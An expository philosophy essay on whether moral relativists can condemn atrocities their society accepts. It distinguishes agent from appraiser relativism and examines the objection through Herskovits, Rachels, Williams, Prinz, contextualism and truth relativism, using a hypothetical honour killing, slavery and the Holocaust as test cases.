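# The objection that moral relativists cannot condemn atrocities their society accepts

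## What moral relativism says, and whose standards it makes decisive

Moral relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a moral code. A moral code here means the fundamental moral standards of a person or group and what those standards imply. The opposing view, moral objectivism, is that some moral judgments are true independently of anyone's code.

According to *Moral Relativism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004, revised June 2026), relativism has ancient precursors but became a prominent topic only in the twentieth century, mainly because of social scientists. The sociologist William Graham Sumner proposed a version in 1906, and the anthropologist Franz Boas and his students, including Ruth Benedict and Melville Herskovits, made relativism influential. In 1947, while the United Nations debated universal human rights, the American Anthropological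 Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that there is no way to show that one culture's values are better than another's.

If moral judgments can be assessed only by a moral code, then slavery seems to be just in a slave society, and nobody has grounds to object to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* reports that many critics regard this as the most serious objection to relativism. The strength of the objection depends on the version of relativism, and one invented case is enough to show how the versions differ.

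Suppose society A's moral code permits a family to kill a daughter who marries against the family's wishes, while society B's code forbids it. A daughter in A marries a man she chose against her family's wishes, and her brother, who accepts A's code without reservation, kills her. Two other people have an opinion about the killing: a woman in A who opposes the custom, and an outsider who lives in B and shares B's code. All three know the same facts about the marriage, the killing and the consequences.

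### Three claims that go by the same name

Anthropologists can establish that A and B have different codes. Descriptive relativism is the general claim that societies differ like this, deeply and more than they agree. An objectivist can accept all of this and add that A's code is mistaken about daughters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people also hold diverse views about how human beings came to exist, and it does not follow that there is no correct account.

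A metaethical relativist holds that "the killing was wrong" is true relative to B's code and false relative to A's, but neither true nor false absolutely. Some relativists make the claim about justification instead of truth. That version is harmless if it means only that people in two societies may have different evidence, but relativists usually mean that the standards of justification themselves differ and that there is no rational way to settle which to use. When philosophers argue about "moral relativism", they mostly mean this metaethical claim.

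It takes an argument to get from the descriptive claim that societies disagree about morality to moral relativism. The usual argument is that some moral disagreements would survive even if both sides were fully informed and reasoned well. In *Morality is a Culturally Conditioned Response*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz contrasts morality with science, where better observations and instruments lead people to agree. He thinks that when societies converge morally, it is usually because one has dominated the other. Objectivists reply that ignorance, habit, fear and self-interest are enough to explain the lack of convergence. The objection about atrocities does not depend on how that dispute is resolved, because the critic grants relativism for the sake of argument and looks at what follows.

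Normative relativism is the claim that we should not interfere with people who live by a different code or, on some versions, even judge them. Herskovits conflated this with the metaethical claim, writing that in practice "the philosophy of relativism is a philosophy of tolerance". Most philosophers now think the metaethical claim does not imply the normative one. If B's code tells its members to prevent such killings wherever they can, then "we ought to stop the killings" is true relative to that code, and relativism by itself gives them no reason not to intervene. "Everyone ought to tolerate other codes" is also a moral judgment, so if relativism is right, it is true only relative to codes that value tolerance. Bernard Williams called the inference from relativity to tolerance "vulgar relativism". Relativists themselves accept this point. Prinz, for example, denies that relativism entails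 tolerance or any other moral value.

The word "relativism" has two further uses that cause confusion. Tilley (2000) points out in *Cultural Relativism* that anthropologists today usually use "cultural relativism" for a rule of method, such as studying every custom in its context or keeping one's own moral convictions out of the research, and seldom for an ethical view. A fieldworker in A can follow both rules and still believe that the killing was objectively wrong. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, uses "normative moral relativism" for the claim that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands, not for the claim that we should leave them alone.

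### Circumstances, scepticism and expressivism

Nearly everybody agrees that what is right varies with circumstances, and agreeing to this does not make someone a relativist. Lying in court to avoid a fine is wrong, but lying to a madman to protect his intended victim is not. Harman gives two other examples. Jack ought to pay George ten dollars and Mary ought not, because only Jack borrowed the money. People ought to drive on the left in England and on the right in France, but both follow from a single principle, that drivers ought to keep to the side set by law and custom.

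Harman says moral relativism requires a case in which two people are both subject to some moral demands, but one demand binds only one of them, and no further moral demand on both explains this difference by their situations. A relativist in this sense can still hold that other moral demands bind everyone.

The killing is relevant only if people who agreed on the facts would still disagree about it. Tilley imagines a culture that burns the first-born of each family alive at the age of two, believing that nothing else will make plagues less frequent. Its members may care about children as much as anyone does, but they are mistaken about how to prevent plagues. If people in A killed disobedient daughters out of a similar mistake, believing, say, that such marriages bring on famine, the outsider could argue with them about famine, and A and B might turn out to share a standard after all. The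 three people in the example therefore have to agree on the facts and disagree about what a family may do to a daughter.

If a relativist defends the brother by saying that everyone ought to follow the code of their own society, she is applying one moral principle to everyone and treating membership of A as one more circumstance, like being in France. Harman doubts that such a view counts as relativism at all. J. David Velleman makes the same point in the chapter that appears as LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, using two African peoples, the Mbuti and the Kikuyu. Anyone, relativist or not, could accept that needing shelter and being an Mbuti is a reason to build a lean-to, while needing shelter and being a Kikuyu is a reason to build a hut. The relativist has to say that the same set of facts is a complete reason for a lean-to among the Mbuti and for a hut among the Kikuyu.

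Harman replies that whatever explains the difference need not be a moral principle. It may be rational for one person, given what he already accepts, to accept a certain demand, and not rational for another. This reply matters more for how we classify the view than for the objection, because the brother has done nothing wrong whether the reason is a universal rule about following local codes or that no rule against the killing applies to him.

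Other critics of objectivism treat "the killing was wrong" differently from relativists. A moral sceptic holds that neither the outsider nor the brother is justified in any opinion about whether it was wrong. An error theorist, such as J. L. Mackie, holds that the sentence is false whoever says it, because there is no such property as wrongness. An expressivist holds that the outsider is voicing disapproval, much as if she had booed, and that her sentence is neither true nor false, except perhaps in the thin sense that anyone who asserts a sentence will also call it true.

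The relativist, by contrast, says that moral sentences can be true in a more substantial sense, relative to a code. Velleman says in the LibreTexts chapter that a relativist must deny that a universal morality exists and also assert that local ones do, or else she is a nihilist.

The distinction between relativism and expressivism is less settled than the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Blackburn and others think that expressivism avoids the problems of relativism, while Philippa Foot and others think that views like his are a form of relativism. Harman notes that an emotivist (an expressivist who takes moral judgments to express feelings) can hold that her own principles apply to everyone, and so condemn the brother by them without supposing that he shares them.

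### The agent's code or the speaker's

If moral judgments are relative to a code, the relativist has to specify whose. When the outsider judges the brother, the judgment could be relative to his code or to hers.

Agent relativism is the view that an act should be judged by the code of the person who does it. Appraiser relativism is the view that a moral judgment should be assessed by the code of the person who makes or assesses it. Tilley borrows the terms from the philosopher David Lyons, who in 1976 distinguished "agent's-group" from "appraiser's-group" relativism. On either view, the code can be the individual's or their society's. Here that choice makes no difference to agent relativism, since the brother and his society agree, but it changes one verdict under appraiser relativism.

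| Who says "the killing was wrong" | Agent relativism | Appraiser relativism, using the code of the speaker's society | Appraiser relativism, using the speaker's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brother | False | False | False |
| The woman in A who opposes the custom | False | False | True |
| The outsider in B | False | True | True |

For the agent relativist, it doesn't matter who is speaking. The killing accords with the code of the man who did it, provided that A's code permits it once everything its standards imply is taken into account, so anyone who calls it wrong speaks falsely. An outsider who condemns the brother is therefore mistaken, rather than tactless or imperialist.

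For the appraiser relativist the outsider speaks truly. She is judging by a code that forbids the killing, and the brother's acceptance of a different code does not alter that. But the brother, if he replies that he did nothing wrong, speaks truly as well. (Relativists disagree about whether the two sentences mean different things or have the same meaning and differ only in truth.)

The woman in A is in the worst position. Her condemnation is false under agent relativism, and also under appraiser relativism if the relevant code is her society's. It is true only if the relevant code is her own. Tilley argues that, on the agent version, a person who peacefully resists his culture's racial discrimination is a wrongdoer because his deeds conflict with its norms. On the appraiser version, he argues, anyone who criticises the norms of their own culture always says something false.

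The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers often call this individual version subjectivism and reserve "relativism" for the group version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that few people hold it, because it appears to make each person's moral opinions correct just because he holds them. That doesn't follow if a code includes what a person's standards imply, since people can misjudge those implications. The brother's own standards might condemn what he did, though the example stipulates that they don't.

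Someone can hold appraiser relativism without agent relativism, or the reverse, and people come to the two views for different reasons. *A ‘Parallel Arguments’ Response to Harman’s Case for Appraiser Relativism* traces appraiser relativism to puzzlement about why reasonable people who listen to one another go on disagreeing if there are objective moral facts. Agent relativists start from doubt that a person could have a duty to do something he could not possibly be brought to care about. This doubt makes his duties depend first on his own psychology, and it takes a further step to make them depend on his society's code. A brother who could be brought to care about his sister's life would be a problem for an agent relativist of this kind, whatever the custom in A.

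The two versions also have different weaknesses. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, “Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence”* (2009), Lyons thought that the charge of incoherence applies mainly to appraiser relativism, because that view allows two people to make opposite and equally valid judgments of the same act. Agent relativism allows only one valid judgment of each act, at least if the agent belongs to only one group, because it rejects an outsider's judgment that conflicts with the standards of the agent's group.

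Harman was the best-known defender of relativism from the 1970s to the 2010s, and his view has features of both versions. He holds that when a relativist says simply that someone acted wrongly, she presupposes that she, her audience and the person she is judging all accept the same morality. On this view, if the brother does not accept the outsider's morality, she misuses moral language when she judges him this way.

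The leading defenders today are David Wong, Prinz and Velleman. Prinz is an individual appraiser relativist. He holds that the speaker's own sentiment of disapproval makes "the killing was wrong" true when she says it. Velleman ties wrongness to communities, so an Mbuti who calls a practice wrong is speaking of what is wrong for the Mbuti. On that account, it is less clear what the outsider's verdict on the brother could mean if she is speaking only of what is wrong for members of B. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, Wong (2023) argues for a "bounded plurality" of true moralities, meaning that more than one morality is true but some codes fall outside the bounds.

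Critics often describe a simpler form of relativism. Lang, in *Moral Relativism & Cultural Chauvinism*, defines relativism as the view that each culture is answerable only to its own standards, so an outsider's judgment loses its usual force. This is agent relativism, or close to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls appraiser relativism the more common position, and an appraiser relativist in B can truly say that the brother did wrong.

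## The objection, premise by premise

### A dispute about Nazi Germany

Critics of relativism often target the anthropology of the 1940s and 1950s, particularly that of Melville Herskovits. Brown (2008), in *Cultural Relativism 2.0*, finds this tiresome because few anthropologists today accept Herskovits's version. But the objection about atrocities is as old as that version, and another anthropologist, Julian Steward, pressed it against Herskovits.

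Herskovits wrote the statement on human rights that the American Anthropological Association published in 1947. UNESCO was then conducting a survey on human rights to help the United Nations commission preparing the Universal Declaration. The Association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* says Herskovits wrote the 1947 text in a personal capacity, and that it only later came to stand for an official position. But in *Letters to the Contrary*, Goodale reports finding an archived letter that makes this doubtful. In it, Herskovits tells the Association's president that he has revised his reply to UNESCO so that it can go to the United Nations "from the Association".

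Herskovits feared that a universal declaration would encode Euro-American ideas about the individual and private property, and so serve imperialism. The lecturer in Pomona College's *Relativism and Tolerance* (2019) thinks he may have been right about the politics, since governments regularly cite the rights of women or minorities to justify invading other countries. But the Statement also claimed that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". Two years after the war, this raised the obvious question of whether Germans who lived as Nazi society defined freedom had been free.

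One passage in the Statement seems meant to answer the objection. Where a state denies its citizens a say in government or tries to conquer weaker peoples, the Statement suggests appealing to the "underlying cultural values" of its people, so that they come to see what their government is doing. The Pomona lecturer thinks this obviously refers to the Nazis.

Steward and H. G. Barnett published replies to the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) in 1948. Steward assumed that "respect for cultural differences" was not meant to cover the values of Nazi Germany, where the individual had realised his personality through the Youth movement. He suspected that the passage about underlying values was a loophole to exclude Germany, and he called it "the fatal breach in the dyke". He asked what anthropologists thought of caste in India, or of the racial caste system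 in the United States, if they could condemn Germany. He also doubted that outsiders could pick out a culture's good values and use them against the bad ones, given how much anthropologists had stressed that a culture's values are interconnected.

Steward thought the choice was between tolerating everything and fighting intolerance and conquest in all their forms. That is too stark, since people with moral standards can use them to decide which practices to oppose, and how hard. But Herskovits could not easily say this, because the Statement denied that there was any scientific basis for judging between cultures. He needed grounds for condemning Germany that did not come from his own values, so he looked for them in German culture. The Pomona lecturer thinks this would have been in bad faith, because the anthropologists' own standards made them want to object.

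The Association's members adopted a very different declaration in 1999, which calls on anthropologists to protest when people use human differences as a basis for violence and abuse. Undergraduates seem to have moved in the other direction. Brown says his students increasingly accept almost anything that fits the agent's culture. He describes as typical a student who asks about Aztec human sacrifice, "Who are we to say that it was wrong?"

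### The textbook version

Many philosophy students first meet the objection in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, a chapter of James Rachels's textbook *The Elements of Moral Philosophy*. Rachels lists five claims that cultural relativists have made:

1. Different societies have different moral codes.
2. A society's code determines what is right within that society.
3. There is no objective standard for judging one society's code better than another's.
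4. Our own code has no special status.
5. It is arrogant to judge other cultures, and we should always tolerate them.

He points out that these claims are independent of one another, so that some could be true and others false.

Rachels then asks what would follow if cultural relativism were true. We could not say that the Chinese government was wrong to have its troops kill peaceful protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. An Indian who wondered whether the caste system was right would only have to check whether it conformed to her society's code. Nobody could say that the position of women has improved since the nineteenth century, because the old arrangements conformed to the standards of their time. But we want to say that slavery is wrong wherever it occurs and that societies can make moral progress. Rachels concludes that relativism cannot be right, because it implies that these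 judgments make no sense.

The objection contains three arguments, which rely on different claims from the list. The first, based on claim 2, is that relativism makes atrocities permissible. The second, based on claim 5, is that relativism prevents anyone from condemning them. The third, based on claims 3 and 4, is that a person who approves of an atrocity is no more mistaken than one who condemns it. Since a relativist can accept some of these claims without the others, each argument needs its own assessment.

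### The permission argument

1. If relativism is true, whatever a society's code permits is right in that society.
2. The codes of some societies permitted slavery.
3. So if relativism is true, slavery was right in those societies.
4. But slavery was not right in those societies.
5. So relativism is false.

The argument is valid, so a relativist has to reject premise 1, 2 or 4. Premise 2 is less obvious than it looks, because people's customs can conflict with their own deeper standards. But suppose at least one slave society had a code that really did permit slavery.

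Premise 1 states agent relativism, with the society's code as the standard. On this view, as the philosopher Shelly Kagan explains in *Relativism*, if the code of the relevant society permits an act, then the act is permissible "full stop", and anyone who denies this is "simply mistaken". Kagan compares morality on this view to nutrition. One person ought to eat dairy products because she is short of calcium, another ought to avoid them because he is lactose intolerant, and there is a fact of the matter in both cases. In the same way, it would be a fact that a slaveholder in a slave society did nothing wrong. The agent relativist therefore has to accept step 3 and deny premise 4.

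The relativist might hope to weaken the objection by specifying whose code binds whom. Rachels considers the German invasion of Poland in 1939, which may have conformed to Nazi ideals. He replies on the relativist's behalf that a culture's norms are supreme only within its own bounds, so German soldiers came under Polish norms, which excluded the mass slaughter of Poles, once they entered Poland. Kagan calls this the location version of relativism. He suspects that most people instead have in mind the membership version, on which travellers remain bound by their own society's code. On that version, the soldiers were still bound by the German code in Poland. But even the location version helps the relativist only with atrocities committed abroad. It gives her no grounds to condemn the persecution of German Jews inside Germany, if the German code permitted it, or a slaveholder living in a society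 that accepts slavery.

An appraiser relativist can reject premise 1. If her code forbids slavery, then "slavery in ancient Athens was wrong" is true relative to that code, and she can assert it. The premise seems to apply to her because "right in that society" is ambiguous. It might mean only that the society's code permitted slavery, but objectivists believe this too, and it does not conflict with premise 4 as the critic intends it. The conflict arises only if the phrase means that slaveholders there acted rightly, which the appraiser relativist denies.

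### The silence argument

1. If relativism is true, an outsider who condemns what a society's code permits is either saying something false or speaking out of turn.
2. The codes of some societies permitted slavery.
3. So if relativism is true, outsiders who condemn slavery in those societies are either saying something false or speaking out of turn.
4. But some outsiders who condemn it speak truly, and they are entitled to.
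5. So relativism is false.

An agent relativist has to say that an outsider who condemns the slaveholder is saying something false, which is a different fault from speaking out of turn. If the slaveholder did nothing wrong, it is false to say that he did.

The relativist also has to find fault with the outsider's code. Kagan observes that moral codes usually contain principles such as "lying is forbidden", not "lying is forbidden to members of this society". If two codes conflict, the relativist he describes has to say that both are mistaken, because each includes claims about people it does not bind. An abolitionist code that forbids anyone to own slaves would then be wrong about slaveholders elsewhere. This is awkward for someone who wanted to avoid ranking one society's morality above another's, because she now has to say that nearly all moral codes are mistaken.

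The appraiser relativist avoids this because she says that the outsider speaks truly. But Rachels also worries about people who criticise their own society, and that worry does apply to one form of appraiser relativism. If moral claims are judged by the code of the speaker's society, an Indian who condemns caste speaks falsely, like the woman in A. An appraiser relativist who uses each speaker's own code avoids this problem.

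Neither form of relativism implies the remaining charge, that the critic is speaking out of turn. A relativist would have to add a separate rule against judging or interfering. Under agent relativism, a member of B whose code requires her to restrain the brother would be right to do so, even though she could not truly say that he was about to do wrong.

### Williams on vulgar relativism

Williams (1972, *Interlude*) explained how people come to add this rule without noticing. He describes vulgar relativism as three propositions. The first is that "right" can only mean "right for a given society". The second is that "right for a given society" has a functionalist sense, meaning roughly that what is right for a society is what helps to keep it going. The third, which the vulgar relativist thinks follows, is that it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of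 another.

Williams says this is inconsistent, because the word "wrong" in the third proposition is not relative to any society. His example is human sacrifice among the Ashanti of West Africa. Someone says that human sacrifice was "right for" the Ashanti. She takes this to mean that it was right among the Ashanti, and then that human sacrifice among the Ashanti was right, so outsiders had no business interfering. The theory doesn't support this conclusion about what outsiders may do. At most, it allows that leaving the Ashanti alone was right for our society, in the sense of being useful to it. Williams replies that she meant more than this, and that even this claim is very doubtful.

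The functionalist part has its own difficulty, which is defining a society. If we identify a society partly by its values, then it is trivially true that it cannot survive without them. If a society survives as long as its members live and have descendants, then it can usually survive a change of values. Williams complains that some Welsh nationalists suggest that forgetting Welsh would be literally lethal. Between these two readings there is a real empirical question about how much of a society's life depends on a given practice and how badly people would fare without it. The answer matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to interfere, but Williams says that it cannot settle the decision.

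Williams also asks what a vulgar relativist would do if she came across a human sacrifice. When Cortez's men saw the Aztec temples, they were horrified. Williams thinks it would be absurd to dismiss their horror as parochial, because it showed that they regarded the Indians as men and not as wild animals, which their conduct did not always show. Someone might answer that the Spaniards had no right to be in Mexico. Williams replies that this is itself a non-relative moral judgment, and that it doesn't settle what they should have done once they were there. He asks whether a burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody is obliged not to interfere because he is trespassing.

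Williams was not recommending intervention. He accepted that people have often interfered in other societies when they shouldn't have, without understanding them, and with more brutality than they were trying to stop. He took these as reasons against particular interventions, but denied that the nature of morality gives a general reason against all of them.

This criticism applies to Herskovits's Statement, and probably to the student who asked who we are to judge the Aztecs. It doesn't apply to a relativist who gives up the third proposition, and some relativists think little is lost by doing so. Renteln, in *Relativism and the Search for Human Rights*, argues that the central insight of relativism is enculturation (the process by which people absorb their society's standards), not tolerance. She holds that relativism, understood this way, permits moral criticism.

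The Pomona lecturer adds that a relativist who believes in human rights will be exactly as inclined to intervene abroad as she was before she became a relativist. In other class notes, the lecturer concludes that relativism is "useless" because nobody can derive anything from it about what to do. This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to base tolerance on relativism, but it also means that relativism gives critics of slavery no reason to keep quiet.

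### The symmetry charge

1. If relativism is true, the outsider's judgment that slavery was wrong is true relative to her code, and the slaveholder's judgment that it was permissible is true relative to his.
2. If relativism is true, neither code is correct in any further sense.
3. So if relativism is true, the outsider and the slaveholder are equally right.
4. But they are not equally right, because the slaveholder was mistaken and the outsider is not.
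5. So relativism is false.

This argument grants all the appraiser relativist's replies to the other two. An outsider can condemn slavery as strongly as she likes, and what she says is true. The objection is to what she must concede to the slaveholder.

Some relativists make this concession willingly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one way to argue for relativism is to claim that some moral disagreements are faultless, meaning that neither side has made a mistake. A disagreement about how much adults owe their elderly parents could plausibly be faultless, but that is much harder to believe of a disagreement about the slave trade.

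The same thing happens with moral progress. An appraiser relativist can answer Rachels by saying that the abolition of slavery was progress, judged by her current standards. But a planter who called abolition a decline would be speaking just as truly by his own standards, and on her view he would not have overlooked anything.

Premise 1 needs rewording when the objection is aimed at agent relativism, because on that view the outsider's condemnation of the slaveholder is not true. She can truly say only that slaveholding would be wrong in her own society. The charge then becomes that a society that keeps slaves and a society that forbids slavery are each right about their own members, and that neither has the better code. Both versions of the objection depend on premise 2, so the charge applies to both kinds of relativism. A relativist who thinks that some codes are unacceptable, as Wong does,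 can reject premise 2 for those codes. Others accept both premises but deny that step 3 follows, and ask from whose standpoint the two are equally right.

### Whether the objection begs the question

Relativists often complain that these arguments are circular. Premise 4 of the symmetry charge is the clearest case. It means that the slaveholder was mistaken in a sense that doesn't depend on anyone's moral code. Objectivists believe this about slavery and relativists deny it, so a critic who assumes it hardly needs the rest of the argument.

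The critic can reply that the same charge would apply to every valid argument against a view, since the premises together rule the view out and anyone who holds it must reject one of them. An argument begs the question only if nobody would have a reason to accept the premise without already accepting the conclusion. People who believe that the Holocaust was wrong did not infer this from moral objectivism, which most of them have never thought about.

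The critic can then attack relativism itself, using a form of argument that G. E. Moore used against sceptics about knowledge. Moore said he was more certain that he knew he was looking at a pencil than he was of any assumption behind the sceptic's argument. The usual argument for relativism also rests on assumptions. One is that some moral disagreements would survive even if both sides were fully informed and reasoned well, which is a conjecture about conditions nobody has observed. Another is that neither side in such a disagreement is right except relative to a code, which is a disputed philosophical principle. The critic says we have more reason to believe that the Holocaust was wrong, and not only relative to a code, than to believe either assumption. If the assumptions conflict with that belief, we should give them up.

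This seems right as a reply to agent relativism, and the critic doesn't need the words "full stop". If the code of the perpetrators' society permitted the killing, agent relativism implies that it is false to say they did wrong. Only an extraordinarily good argument could make that credible, and the argument from disagreement isn't nearly good enough.

The objection is harder to make against appraiser relativism. An appraiser relativist whose code condemns genocide agrees that the Holocaust was wrong, and she may be as certain of it as anyone. She disputes only the words "full stop", and it isn't obvious that our certainty extends to them. She can also agree that the Holocaust would still have been wrong if the Nazis had won the war and brought everyone up to approve of it, because she judges that imagined world by the code she actually has. So a critic can't use that case to show that we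 are certain of the "full stop" too.

The relativist can't say that a Nazi who had all his facts straight, and reasoned impeccably from his own standards, would still be making a mistake that did not depend on anyone's moral code. The critic needs us to be surer of this claim than of the premises for relativism. Some people find it obvious, though how many is a question for surveys of ordinary intuitions. But actual Nazis believed many false things about Jews, and some of our confidence that they were mistaken may come from that. It is harder to know what to think about an imaginary Nazi who believes none of them.

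Moore's case is also different because hardly anyone sincerely doubts that there are pencils, whereas members of societies that approve of atrocities may feel as certain as we do. Rachels opens his chapter with Herodotus's story of the Greeks, who burned their dead fathers, and the Callatians, who ate theirs. Each group was horrified by the other's custom. A relativist can say that upbringing produces this kind of certainty whatever the content of the code. The critic should answer that her belief about the Holocaust has held up under a great deal of information and argument, so she isn't relying on how strongly she feels. This is a good answer to someone who wants to cast doubt on whether the Holocaust was wrong, but a less good one to the appraiser relativist, who never doubted it. The information and argument were mostly about what the Nazis did and why it was terrible, and very little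 was about whether "wrong" is relative to a code.

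## Condemning the practice by one's own standards

If the outsider in B is an appraiser relativist, she can truly say that the brother did wrong, as long as her code makes no exception for families abroad. Her code may let her blame him less because of his upbringing, but his upbringing doesn't affect whether he did wrong. If her code supports it, she can also shelter other daughters who flee from A, or press her government not to send them back.

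This is the standard relativist reply to the objection about atrocities. Critics rarely deny that she can say all of it, but they doubt that her words still condemn the brother once she has explained what makes them true. Relativists give two different explanations of what makes such words true.

### What makes the outsider's judgment true

Contextualism is the view that what a moral sentence says changes with the speaker, as it does with "I am hungry". Harman and the philosopher James Dreier both hold versions of it. As Brogaard (2008) explains in *Moral Contextualism and Moral Relativism*, they think that moral words contain a hidden variable whose default value is the speaker. If we ignore some complications (Harman also brings in motives that the speaker shares with her audience), the truth condition is:

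- "x is wrong", said by S, is true if and only if x violates S's code.

Truth relativism comes from the work of Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane. On this view, everyone who says "the killing was wrong" says the same thing, but its truth depends on the code of whoever is assessing it:

- "x is wrong", whoever says it, is true as assessed by J if and only if x violates J's code.

Standard semantics evaluates what a sentence says at a possible world and a time, both normally set by the occasion on which somebody utters it. Truth relativists add a judge, who is set by the occasion on which somebody assesses it. For most sentences, such as "I am human", the truth value is the same whoever the judge is. But truth relativists think the judge matters for some words, perhaps "tasty" and perhaps "wrong". Pérez-Navarro (2022) extends MacFarlane's theory to moral claims in *The Way Things Go*, while noting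 that MacFarlane himself does not argue for moral relativism.

Isidora Stojanovic observes in her handbook chapter *Relativism* that most metaethical views philosophers used to call relativist are, in these terms, contextualist or even expressivist. The label matters less than the results, which differ in the running example. The table uses each person's own code.

| Statement | What it says, on contextualism | Contextualism, whoever assesses it | Truth relativism, assessed by the outsider | Truth relativism, assessed by the brother |
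|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider: "The killing was wrong" | The killing violates the outsider's code | True | True | False |
| Brother: "The killing was not wrong" | The killing does not violate the brother's code | True | False | True |
| Woman in A: "The killing was wrong" | The killing violates the woman's code | True | True | False |

On both accounts the outsider's condemnation is true when she assesses it herself. But a contextualist must also concede that the brother speaks truly when he denies that the killing was wrong. This doesn't contradict her condemnation, because she takes his denial to be about his code, but it is a strange thing to concede to a man who has just killed his sister. A truth relativist concedes much less, since she says that the killing was wrong and that the brother's denial is false. She adds that his denial is true as he assesses it, but only when someone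 asks her about semantics.

Truth relativism also helps the woman in A more than contextualism does, at least if the relevant code is a society's. A contextualist in B would have to say that the woman speaks falsely when she condemns the killing, because her words are about A's code, even though the outsider condemns it in the same words. A truth relativist in B assesses her statement by B's code and agrees with her. But the woman would still have to call her own statement false, because she assesses it by A's code.

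### Prinz's answer

Prinz makes moral truth relative to a person's sentiments, while other relativists make it relative to a moral code. The outsider is appalled by what the brother did, and on Prinz's account that is enough to make her statement that it was wrong true. If the brother feels only that he has done his duty, his denial is also true.

In *Morality is a Culturally Conditioned Response*, Prinz considers the complaint that relativists cannot criticise Hitler. He points out that Hitler had many of his facts wrong, and replies that the problem with Hitler's values was that they were pernicious, not that they were false. He adds that people under threat have a strong motive to defend themselves and their way of life.

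The critic will ask what "pernicious" means here. If it means that Hitler's values led to the deaths of millions of people, then a committed Nazi could agree. If it means that the values were morally bad, then on Prinz's theory the claim's truth again depends on the speaker's sentiments, and a Nazi who admires those values can truly deny it. The critic wanted a criticism that a Nazi could not truly reject, and neither reading provides one. Prinz would say that nobody can provide one. On his view, to condemn Hitler just is to judge him out of hatred for what he did, and we can do that because we do hate what he did.

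Prinz's point about self-defence is less useful. It applies to a regime that invades its neighbours, but nobody in B has anything to fear from the brother. If the outsider objects to the killing, she does so because she cares about what happened to the daughter. Prinz would do better to rely on that concern, since people can be horrified by what one stranger does to another.

One objection is that the killing would become acceptable if she read so many reports from A that they stopped moving her, which would be absurd. Prinz can reply that a sentiment is a lasting disposition to react in certain ways, so being tired or numb does not remove it. Even if she lost the disposition altogether, the killing would still be wrong in that case when judged by her present sentiments, just as the Holocaust is wrong by those sentiments in a world where the Nazis won.

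### Whether the outsider and the brother contradict each other

If the outsider is talking about her code and the brother about his, they seem to be talking past each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to two people in different places, one saying the sun is shining and the other saying it isn't. Philosophers call this the problem of lost disagreement, and Suikkanen (2024) notes in *Moral Relativism and Moral Disagreement* that some of them reject relativism because of it. The problem bears directly on the objection about atrocities, because a person who condemns the killing normally means to reject the brother's defence of it.

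Brogaard sets out the linguistic evidence against contextualism. In one example, John says that female infibulation (a form of genital cutting) is wrong, and Mary replies that she disagrees, though they agree about all the non-moral facts. This exchange sounds normal. But if John says "I am hungry" and Mary replies that she disagrees because she isn't hungry, she has misunderstood the word "I". If contextualism is correct, Mary makes the same kind of mistake both times, yet hardly anyone notices it in the moral exchange.

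People also take back their moral claims. In another of Brogaard's examples, John comes home from a country where infibulation is routine and no longer thinks it wrong. When Mary reminds him of what he used to say, he answers that he was mistaken. A contextualist would expect him to say that he was right then too, and that his standards have changed. "Tall" does work this way, since someone who calls Michael Jordan tall for a man and later says he isn't tall for a professional basketball player has nothing to take back.

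The same evidence can be seen in a case that matters more for the objection. Suppose a woman in A defended such killings for years but has come to think them monstrous. She doesn't want to be told that her earlier claims were true. A truth relativist can agree with her that they were false, because she now assesses them by her current code.

Brogaard prefers a less familiar form of contextualism to truth relativism because she thinks it explains the same evidence without such a radical change to semantics. In this form, "wrong" means the same thing whoever says it, but the occasion of use still determines the standard by which the statement is true or false. A contextualist could also say that ordinary speakers wrongly assume that moral truth is absolute. Relativism would then be a proposal about what people should think, not a description of what they already mean. This reply is coherent,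 but anyone who gives it must accept that the relativist's condemnation is not quite the one the objector asked for.

Sodoma (2021) presents the problem as a dilemma in *Moral Relativism, Metalinguistic Negotiation, and the Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*. Relativists want to say that different moral codes give conflicting verdicts and that the codes are nevertheless, in some sense, on a par. If the outsider and the brother really disagree, one of them apparently has a false belief about whether the killing was wrong, so the codes are not on a par. If they don't really disagree, their views are compatible, so the codes don't conflict.

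Velleman and the philosopher Carol Rovane accept that people with such different moralities do not disagree, but they deny that this makes the people's views compatible. Rovane says the views have no logical relation to each other, so nobody can combine them. Velleman says a practical disagreement remains. Sodoma finds Rovane's revision of logic ad hoc and thinks Velleman does not develop his suggestion far enough. Other relativists try to show that the outsider and the brother do disagree.

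**Truth relativism.** If both of them are talking about the same content, which she accepts and he rejects, then they contradict each other in the ordinary way. Neither has made a mistake, because each believes something that is true as he or she assesses it. Sodoma agrees that this gives the relativist a real disagreement, but she thinks the disagreement is idle because it gives neither person a reason to reconsider. If friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and one gets $43 each while another gets $45, both have a reason to check their sums, whereas two people who disagree about whether licorice is tasty have no such reason. Moral disagreements seem to give people at least some reason to think again, which is hard to explain if those disagreements are always faultless.

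When the disagreement is about an atrocity, people who press the objection want the brother, not the outsider, to reconsider whether the killing was wrong. But if he understands truth relativism, he learns from her protest only that his opinion is false by her code, which he already knew. He has no reason to reconsider unless she can draw his attention to something in his own code.

A relativist can instead locate the conflict in the two people's attitudes or plans. On Sodoma's broad definition, two people disagree if neither could coherently add the other's attitude, which need not be a belief, to their own. The outsider opposes such killings and the brother supports them, and nobody could coherently do both. Their plans also conflict, because she intends to help the next daughter get away and he intends to prevent it, and one person could not rationally intend both.

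In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Relativism*, Sturgeon (1994) describes a position on which people who share basic moral principles can have contradictory moral beliefs, while people with different basic principles disagree only in attitude. He says none of the relativists he discusses wants to adopt it, because they oppose the idea that moral judgments mainly express attitudes. Some of them have since softened their opposition. According to Sodoma, Harman suggested in 1996 that relativists could use moral words partly to express their attitude towards certain standards, and Wong wrote in 2006 that this way of analysing moral concepts was partly correct.

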